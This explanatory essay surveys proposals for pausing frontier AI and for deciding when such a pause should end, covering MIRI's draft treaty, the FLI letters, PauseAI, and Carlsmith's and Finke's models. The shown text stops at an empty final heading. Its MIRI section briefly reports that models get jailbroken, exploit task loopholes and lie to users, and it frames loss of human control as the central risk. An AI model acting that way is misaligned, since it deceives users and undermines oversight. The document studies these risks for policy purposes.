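# Technical alignment research as the condition for ending a pause on frontier AI

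## What a pause on frontier AI is and why it needs a way to end

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. Systems at the frontier one year are ordinary a few years later. A pause on frontier AI is a deliberate stop to some of the work that produces these systems. One company can pause, several can pause together, or all states can pause under an agreement. A pause usually targets large training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities, but it can also cover testing or release.

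People call for pauses for several reasons, including job losses and biological weapons. Alignment is the reason that most sharply raises the question of when to resume. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. The fear is that companies will build superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to align it, and that humans will then permanently lose control of it.

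### Kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause vary widely. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided on its own to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models while it did safety and security work, as it recounts in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

A halt is international, enforced and open-ended. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes one as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". The team thinks that could take decades.

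In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced rate. Advocates also call this "pacing". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry in September 2026 to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop if a stated danger sign appears before stated protections are ready, and to resume once those protections are in place. OpenAI proposes a rule of this kind for all developers. Before going beyond each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards around its model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and security against theft.

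The exit condition is what must be shown to be true before paused work resumes. In MIRI's halt, that condition is justified confidence. A pause can also end on a set date, but that date can arrive without anything having changed.

### The argument in steps

The case for doing research during a pause rests on that last possibility.

1. The next large steps in frontier AI carry a serious risk of catastrophe.
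2. A pause postpones those steps.
3. When work resumes, the risk is what it was before, unless something that bears on it has changed.
4. Four things could change: what researchers know about alignment, how well anyone can measure the risk, how well governments and companies govern the technology, and how able the humans working on the problem are.
5. So anyone who wants the pause to end safely needs work on at least one of the four.

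Supporters of a halt accept much of this. In a table comparing four scenarios, MIRI's team lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the one it favours.

Three of the four routes tend to lead back to the first, alignment research, although the conclusion alone would allow any of them. The exception is if better measurement shows that the risk was low all along. If the risk is high, measuring it does not reduce it. Better governance can keep companies from racing, but a regulator still needs something to check a system against. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to use a pause to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses their plan in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) and observes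 that the enhanced researchers may eventually have to do alignment research on real AI systems anyway.

People dispute each step. Some researchers deny that the next steps in AI development are so dangerous (step 1). Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. The article itself concludes that alignment isn't solved.

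Advocates of a slowdown accept the danger but reject step 2, the claim that gaining time requires a full stop. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Critics of long pauses have good reason to doubt that the risk stays constant during a pause (step 3), because it can rise. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than better chips, has halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that rate continued during a pause, a developer who ignored the pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth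 would do so in about four and a half. These figures describe a bad case, because Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause cuts research and experiments, though automated research could speed it up.

People disagree about which change to work for in step 4 and whether a pause would allow it. Yudkowsky and Soares give priority to improving human ability. Others object that researchers learn about alignment mainly by studying the newest models, in which case a pause would stop the research it was meant to give time for.

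People differ over the conclusion. Some campaigners would stop first and settle the terms for resuming later, which amounts to denying that the work in step 5 must be planned in advance. Companies with conditional pauses in their safety policies write the terms down beforehand. Someone who never wants superintelligence needs no exit condition. Carlsmith thinks permanent refusal would be a serious mistake, and also that it isn't really possible, because restraint in practice will have too many gaps to last.

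### What restraint does for the other two factors

A simple model in Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) makes the relation between stopping and research more exact. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that decide whether this succeeds:

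- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It widens the range. Examples are better control over a system's motives and tighter limits on what a misbehaving system could do.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, and so do safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.
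- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A pause is one form of it. Others are limits on computing power, regulation, and plain caution by one company.

His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where slime covers parts of the rock and gives off poison gas when anyone touches it. A heat lamp melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak torch shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers must be able to stop until they have cleared the way (capability restraint).

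Restraint holds frontier AI capabilities where they are while safety progress and risk evaluation catch up. Without safety progress, the pause would continue indefinitely. If risk evaluation is missing, developers may not realize when it has become safe to continue, or may continue too early. How long restraint can last depends on who exercises it. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as many months as it is ahead. A longer pause requires its rivals to slow down too, which is much harder to arrange across borders.

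How long a pause needs to be depends on how people plan to use the time. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If the problem is hard and they worked on it alone, the pause would have to be very long, which is a large part of why he wants AI systems to do much of the work. He expects biological enhancement of human intelligence to take more than a decade, since someone has to develop the technique, the enhanced people have to come into being, and then they have to do the research. Copying human brains into software would be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

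He also doubts that a single pause is the right approach. Because he does not expect anyone to solve alignment once and for all, he prefers a series of thresholds, each with its own restraint and a realistic way to meet the standard for the next.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting has a price, and the price shows how much has to change. Suppose that resuming today carries a risk *r* of catastrophe and that resuming in a year carries a risk *r′*. Let *b* be the chance that something else kills you during that year, and assume that safe superintelligence would remove such dangers. The chance of coming through is 1 − *r* if work resumes now and (1 − *b*)(1 − *r′*) if it resumes in a year. Waiting is the better choice when

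*r* − *r′* > *b*(1 − *r′*).

Waiting is therefore always justified if risk falls by more than *b* over the year, and a smaller fall is enough if the remaining risk *r′* is high. Carlsmith puts *b* at 0.75% a year for an average individual (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people) and at 0.1% for civilisation as a whole, counting only existential threats other than AI. He rounds these figures to conclude that a delay is worthwhile if misalignment risk falls by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for several years of research and harder to believe for decades.

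The philosopher Nick Bostrom would allow a shorter pause. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom considers only people alive today, assumes their yearly risk of death is 2.5%, and concludes that a few years is about the longest delay that would benefit them. This conclusion holds even if the starting risk from AI is 99%, because it depends on how fast that risk falls. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and that future generations should count morally too.

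The disagreement is about how long to wait. On either set of numbers, a year in which nothing improves is a loss, because *r′* equals *r*, the left side is zero, and the background danger remains. A low starting risk also limits how long a pause makes sense. If the risk of going ahead at once were Dalrymple's 5–8%, even research that removed it entirely would justify waiting only about seven to eleven years at Carlsmith's figure for individuals, though several decades at his figure for civilisation. This reasoning assumes that people eventually want to reach superintelligence, and it leaves out other uses of the time, such as preparing for mass unemployment. Still, it counts against very strict exit conditions. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus, without considering what is lost with each further year.

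### The letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), predates most of this reasoning. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. Failing that, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

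The letter proposed a programme for the six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were to refocus their research on making existing systems more interpretable, robust and aligned, among other things. They were also to work with policymakers to speed up the development of new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. The programme thus covered alignment, measurement and governance, and left out only human enhancement.

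In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute conceded that the letter's governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. It pointed to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed which ones to prohibit and what rules the rest should follow. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for voluntary restraint, but a weaker one for setting the conditions that would end a pause. Biologists already knew enough about containing microbes to write usable rules, whereas nobody in 2023 had a protocol that would have met the letter's standard for a system beyond GPT-4.

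The letter drew a large response but little action. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatures later passed 31,000. A policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics. No laboratory announced the pause, and the six months ended in September 2023.

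The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public support. It set no fixed period. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its latest model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then, WPXI reported. Weeks before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules that tie further gains in capability to proven safety, so that a company that waits does not fall behind.

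## Halting until alignment is a mature science

MIRI has proposed the longest pause that comes with a detailed plan. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in TIME magazine in 2023. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. That November, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's technical governance team published a treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to hold off superintelligence until the critical alignment problems are solved, which may take decades.

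### Why MIRI wants development to stop

A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that an automated training process adjusts. Engineers do not write the behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers therefore cannot say with any certainty why a system made a choice, or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. They add that developers cannot edit the weights to give a system a chosen goal, even though systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks.

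They see companies' failure to solve easier problems as a sign that alignment is not on track. They expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. The unsolved easier problems include "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users, despite their developers' best efforts.

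These failures show that today's training is unreliable, but not that it can't be made reliable in time. The authors say they are not trying to prove how hard alignment is. Their case for a halt needs only a weaker premise: many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

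MIRI also doubts that developers could continue for now and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. In *The Problem*, its general statement of the risk, MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, because giving a system ten times the computing power can take little more than connecting more chips. Developers would also struggle to recognise the last safe level, since nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection.

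### Building an off switch first

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* splits its favoured scenario into two parts. The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI development and deployment across borders. The halt is the later decision to use it. A government that doubts the danger can still help to build the Off Switch, because doing so commits it only to being able to halt.

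The path to a treaty in MIRI's *Summary* follows the same logic. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking the chips on their own territory. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits that each could verify, and finally agree to the ban.

Others close to MIRI are less patient. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A note there advises against small steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late.

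### The draft agreement

The November 2025 draft starts with the United States and China because a halt by either alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The two would therefore lead a coalition, recruit other states by offering access to chips and security guarantees, and pressure those that refused.

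The main limits apply to the size of a training run, which the authors measure by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer has to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² need no permission.

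People may keep using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The proposal treats limits on what a system can do as preferable, but it limits operations because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

The ban would apply well below the frontier. About 30 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. The limit is deliberately low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, which is also why the agreement bans some research.

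Inspectors cannot check training runs unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit of measurement, and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the rules with a cluster too small to declare would be slow. The authors think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult, so they are not confident that the 16-chip threshold could be fully enforced.

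Penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they include targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

### What would have to be true to lift it

The proposal includes four suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions, plus some that world leaders may want to add. It leaves the details open. None of the conditions has a numerical threshold or a named judge, so each raises the questions of who would decide whether it had been met and whether anyone could fail it.

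Under the proposal, the first condition for ending the halt would be a strong alignment research field that has been solving alignment problems for years. The agreement's technical body is the obvious judge, although researchers would presumably assess much of one another's work. Failure on part of this condition would be easy to see, because the proposal lists jailbreaks and lying among the unsolved problems, and anyone with access to an existing model can check whether a proposed fix works. If models could still be jailbroken ten years into a halt, the field would have failed.

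Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because researchers can lengthen a record of success by choosing easier problems. MIRI also holds that the hardest problems arise only in systems that the halt would forbid. Researchers would therefore have to infer success on stronger models from success on weaker ones, and MIRI does not explain when that inference would be justified.

The second condition is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Somebody would have to decide whose opinion counts and how many dissenters a consensus allows. Researchers currently disagree deeply. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The condition may be too hard to meet, because a small group of respected pessimists, perhaps MIRI, could block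 a consensus permanently. Researchers could also agree that the methods work when they don't, because they share a mistake or want to return to the jobs they had before the pause.

Strong controls on misuse and proliferation are easier to test. Inspectors would already be looking for undeclared chips, and governments could hire teams to try to steal a model's weights, with any successful theft clearly showing that the controls had failed. The halt would also help meet this condition over time, since the coalition has to track chips and guard data centres to enforce the ban.

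The fourth condition is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. Anyone could tell whether such a project existed, but people could disagree about whether it was cautious enough until something went wrong. The project is also an odd condition for resuming work, because it is how work would resume, and setting it up would not show that resuming was safe.

World leaders might also want AI-related unemployment, concentration of power, international instability and misuse to be solved or mitigated first. Politicians would judge whether this had happened, and when the halt could end would depend on whether they required solutions or only mitigation. No government has ever solved unemployment, so requiring solutions could prolong the halt forever, while requiring only mitigation would let any government declare success after passing a law. The proposal is open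 to supporters who care about these problems but not about alignment. That makes a coalition easier to assemble, but its members could disagree badly about when the halt had achieved its purpose.

### Who would decide

The four conditions appear in the description of how the agreement would work. As MIRI summarises them, none of the fifteen articles makes any of the conditions binding, but they do provide a way to change the rules.

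An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body sits under the council and can run secret tests on new models and propose new limits. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director can change the limits alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Fundamental changes need an amendment that the whole council accepts, and the parties review the agreement every three years.

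In practice, the halt would probably end in stages. The technical body would propose raising the limit from 10²⁴ operations, and neither government would object. Giving both governments the power to object protects against one country resuming on a whim, but it also lets either country prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being behind in the technology. If both governments wanted to resume, the articles would not require them to wait for a mature alignment field.

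The earlier draft on If Anyone Builds It shared the decision more widely. Its council had fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could change the limits by a simple majority. The newer version shares the decision less widely so that the two leading countries might accept the structure.

The older draft also let member states make voluntary contributions to research on alignment and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. The matching article of the November version provides only for the coalition's regular budget, which is a notable gap in an agreement whose stated purpose includes time for alignment research. MIRI expects the two governments to invest in safety research on the way to a treaty. It describes the treaty as breathing room for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds", but others have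 to organise and pay for that research.

### Why five years might not be enough

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They argue for planning for a pause of decades because they have no estimate of how long alignment will take. Experts disagree widely about how hard the problem is, and it is difficult to be confident that a proposed solution works. A government that has prepared for a long halt can end it early, but it may be unable to extend a halt if it has prepared for only five years.

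They also argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They doubt that AI systems could safely shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasted a long halt with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then use their lead for safety. He said such plans leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

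One reader of the draft complained that it doesn't clearly separate the claim that the world needs to halt for decades from the claim that it might need to. The arguments support only the second claim, so they justify building an agreement that can last for decades but don't settle whether it should last that long.

By Carlsmith's estimates of what would be lost by waiting, eliminating a 10% risk would justify a delay of at most about 14 years for an average individual, and about a century for civilisation as a whole. Someone who counts only people now alive would need to put the risk at about 20% to justify a thirty-year halt, and higher if the halt removed only part of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than that. A government that accepts only the 10% estimate needs a reason to care about later generations as well, or should plan for a shorter halt.

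### More intelligent researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment, so they would use the halt to augment human intelligence first. The draft agreement does not list augmentation among its conditions, but while it restricts general-purpose AI, it expressly permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. Biologists could therefore keep using such tools to study the brain or the genetics of intelligence.

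Augmentation would help end a halt only indirectly, by raising the chance that someone solves alignment. Cleverer researchers would still have to build up a record and persuade their colleagues, and ordinary politicians in Washington and Beijing would then have to trust arguments they might be unable to follow. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about today's researchers, a halt without augmentation could last for decades and bring a solution no closer.

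Time is the main difficulty. A commenter on *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, said that parents are already having very mildly augmented children through embryo selection, but doubted that a shutdown would last until people augmented enough to reduce the danger much had grown up. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, after about eight of the agreement's three-yearly reviews. Augmenting adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, if anyone could do it.

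### Whether the agreement has an exit plan

Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced the agreement on the online forum LessWrong on 18 November 2025. In the comments, a supporter of a shutdown discussed a complaint he had heard from the people behind Plan A, that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan. Under Plan A, a proposal that Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project later released, states would keep developing AI slowly and under joint control.

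He answered that the treaty sets up a standing body with the power to change the rules, and that this body can judge credible safety cases once researchers produce them. He thought any more detailed plan made today would be pretence, and that people who know more should decide later.

A member of the Plan A team replied that a body which approved development on the basis of safety cases would be carrying out Plan A. The member's main objection was that the treaty slows ordinary safety research on existing kinds of AI system, which would have to produce those safety cases. The Plan A side would accept a safety case based on control, meaning limits that stop a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, and would turn to human augmentation if that approach failed. Another commenter thought the treaty already provided for this, because researchers who could show that they were stuck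 for lack of computing power could petition the international body for more. The draft does allow the technical body to authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, though either government can veto them.

The reply is convincing about procedure, since a treaty does not need to specify in 2025 what a good safety case will look like in 2045, and the draft does create a body to review one. It is less convincing about how the research needed for a safety case would get done, because the draft relies on exceptions and outside funding for that work. Both camps expect superintelligence eventually, with international approval, and they differ mostly over how capable AI systems should be allowed to become while the research continues.

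A halt can also end without anyone judging that it is safe to resume. According to another comment on *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, this could happen if an election or a death changes who rules a country, the balance of power shifts, or hidden data centres become easier to build. Companies might then race through the remaining steps at much the same risk as before. Under the draft agreement, a state can leave with twelve months' notice, although the others may use that year to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence first and the risk of tearing up the agreement to build it themselves.

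## Stopping first and settling the conditions for resuming later

MIRI's draft treaty includes loosely defined conditions for lifting a halt. Some campaigners think even these can wait until development has stopped. One is David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he argues that every other effort to make society resilient is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

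Krueger would stop AI development now and decide later how long the stop should last and what would justify ending it. He compares the situation to a house on fire. The occupants put the fire out first. Then they check that nothing is still smouldering, assess the damage, and work out why the fire started and how to prevent another, before deciding whether to turn the stove back on.

He has a political reason for this order. People who agree on stopping may want very different roles for AI afterwards, and a campaign that had to settle those differences first would lose some supporters. He also wants everyone to have a say in the decision, and thinks the public will need time to learn enough about AI. His own ideas for an indefinite pause are mostly social reforms, such as better collective decision-making and a right to appeal to a human against important automated decisions. He says most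 people he talks to are more interested in the technical research a pause would allow.

Krueger makes one exception, which is that uncertainty about what happens after a pause should be resolved beforehand if it would otherwise prevent the pause. This exception may already apply, since Lennart Finke reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that some people see the lack of agreement on how restrictions would end as a barrier to imposing them.

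### How far the analogy goes

The burning house analogy is a good argument about urgency. Governments can reverse a stop, unlike extinction, so anyone who believes the danger is immediate shouldn't wait for agreement on what to do next year.

The house fire analogy works less well once the fire is out. A fire that has been put out stays out without further effort, but a pause lasts only as long as governments enforce it against companies and states that would gain by resuming. Those governments will want to know what they are waiting for. Firefighters can tell when a fire is out, whereas AI researchers have no agreed test for when it is safe to resume. The danger is also harder to see than flames in a house, and many of the people who would have to agree to a pause doubt that it exists.

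A treaty can't really leave the conditions for resuming to be settled later. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty with no clause on ending or withdrawal binds its members, with narrow exceptions, until all of them consent to end it. Leaving out the exit clause therefore gives every member a veto over resuming. Governments also have to decide at the start which research stays legal. If they ban the research that would show when resuming is safe, they won't have good evidence for setting the conditions later.

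### The conditions campaigners do state

Most campaigners say something about when a pause could end. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public support. Strictly read, that wording makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after they were met. *Pause Advocacy*, an online overview of such campaigns, calls the statement a notable escalation from the 2023 letter.

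Polls or votes could measure public support, but they would reveal little about whether a system is safe. Scientific consensus would be more relevant, but someone would have to decide whose opinion counts, as with MIRI's version of the condition. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US partly addresses this problem in *Pause World*. She discounts the near-consensus among people now working on AI because they all work for the industry or depend on it. Independent academics can't keep up, since the models they study are often at least a year old by the time a peer-reviewed paper appears. If companies stopped training ever larger models, outsiders would have time to study the existing ones and form their own view. This is a good reason to expect better science during a pause, but the scientists might still disagree. Elmore lists as an open question whether alignment is possible at all,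 or whether AI must stay below some limit forever.

PauseAI, a separate federation with groups in more than fifteen countries, published a more detailed proposal in October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024). The group wants a treaty signed by all UN members and an international agency to approve large training runs. Training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be legal only if "their safety can be guaranteed". Before release, a model would also have to show no dangerous capabilities in independent tests, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. Even safe systems would need strong democratic control. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI says nobody should ever train systems this powerful.

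The proposal doesn't specify what would count as a guarantee. Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable, so if a guarantee means mathematical proof, the condition may be impossible to meet. Progress on alignment could not satisfy the release test, because a model that is excellent at biology has dangerous abilities even if it is perfectly aligned.

By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had changed the opening of its proposal to ask for a "temporary pause". Critics may find the word misleading, because the earlier version would make the pause permanent if alignment can't be solved. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop AI* suspects that nearly everyone who asks for a pause really wants a stop and uses the softer word to win support. The commenter would prefer that they ask openly for a stop, but fears that dismantling the supply chain for computing power would do lasting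 damage to technological progress.

PauseAI's leaders are fairly open about leaving the conditions for resuming until later. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, write that humanity should not build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control. They call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it appeared. They list five conditions for achieving a pause, including a public mandate and a ready technical framework, but none for ending one. They defend this by arguing that a movement needs a single clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies.

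### The research that campaigners want

People can support stopping first without opposing alignment research, but some campaigners are wary of it. At a conference in Washington in 2026, PauseAI US told its volunteers that it cautiously supports some technical safety work. It does not work with AI companies, because it thinks the industry too easily co-opts people who work inside it.

An attendee who works at MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, explained the caution. Some research labelled as safety mainly makes AI more capable, and other safety research depends on the companies for computing power and access to models. The attendee thought these concerns were reasonable but still welcomed many kinds of alignment research, while expecting most of them to fail. For example, interpretability might help someone train smarter models, but the attendee thought a better understanding of the models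 was probably worth that risk.

The same attendee considered other work useless. In their view, Elon Musk's plan to make AI that "seeks truth" has the wrong goal, and getting a model to refuse to discuss a political topic is not alignment at all. They thought attempts to automate AI research were worse, because these bring dangerous systems closer and do little to align them.

One critic replied that merely cautious support for safety research is "insane" because many AI researchers see no serious risk and will push ahead regardless. If the few who worry hold back, the critic argued, they slow the technology very little and alignment research loses their work. The attendee answered that AI capabilities are so far ahead that alignment probably won't be solved in time, even with much more money. That may be right while development continues, but a pause is meant to remove the deadline. So campaigners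 who expect a pause to succeed have more reason to support alignment research than those who expect it to fail.

### If a pause can collapse

A pause without agreed terms for ending it could fail in two ways. Governments might abandon it early because nobody can say how close it is to ending, or keep it forever because no result would require them to lift it.

A simple model shows how much the first danger matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, whatever happened earlier. The chance that it survives *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ. The pause has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten, and it is more likely than not to have collapsed by the end of the seventh year. The table gives the chance of survival for other rates of collapse.

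| Chance of collapse each year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |

The risk that a pause will collapse hurts slow research programmes most. Suppose one project needs two years and has a 30% chance of solving the problem, while another needs ten years and has a 60% chance. If the risk of collapse is 10% a year, the chance that the pause lasts and the project works is 24% for the quick one and 21% for the slow one. A ten-year project has to be about 2.3 times as likely to work as a two-year project to be the better bet. If a plan depends on waiting 25 years for genetically enhanced children to grow up, there is only a 7% chance that the pause will last that long. Research that produces something useful every year is much safer, because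 a collapse in the sixth year does not erase what people learned in the first five.

The true rate of collapse is unknown, but past treaties offer a rough check on the model's 10% a year. At that rate, a treaty would have about a 4% chance of lasting thirty years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted that long, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so arms control treaties seem to last longer than the model's rate implies. But both are famous treaties, and neither held back a technology from which companies expected enormous profits. The United States has also given notice of leaving the Paris climate agreement twice. The rate is also likely to change, because algorithmic progress would make cheating easier while experienced inspectors would make it harder.

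Campaigners can reply that their work lowers the annual risk of a pause collapsing. Da Rui and Fournes say they are building a constituency that would make a policy politically possible and help it last once it passes. If a well-organised public cut the annual risk from 10% to 5%, a pause would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. That would be a large gain, but the same public could also make it harder to end the pause when the evidence showed that ending it was safe.

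### A date or a condition

Finke compares several ways of relaxing a limit on computing power. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand. Finke rates real progress in safety and social preparedness as a more accurate guide to whether the risk has fallen, but harder to verify. Such conditions also have little precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveys on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment sets criteria for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose.

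The illustrative model can include both kinds of exit. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance of meeting the exit condition in each year the pause lasts. An open-ended pause then has a 47% chance of lasting until they meet it, and otherwise collapses first. If the pause must end after five years even if the condition is unmet, the chance of meeting it in time falls to 31%, and there is a 35% chance that the pause lasts the full five years and development resumes with the condition unmet.

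A fixed date might still be better if it made governments more willing to maintain the pause. In this model, however, the open-ended pause would have to collapse at a rate of about 18% a year, nearly twice that of the dated pause, for the two to do equally well. The comparison also assumes that people can recognise when the condition has been met. If companies can satisfy its wording without making AI safer, the open-ended pause loses much of its advantage.

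Finke recommends a mixture, in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke bases the proposal on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures to take. Under Finke's agreement, however, the restrictions would come first and the members would then work out how to relax them.

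This is close to Krueger's order of events, with a deadline added. The deadline prevents endless postponement, but a government that wants to resume can do so by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft. The period is four months because the fastest large data centre took about that long to build and members might need to respond to a rival outside the agreement.

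### The cost of a pause that never ends

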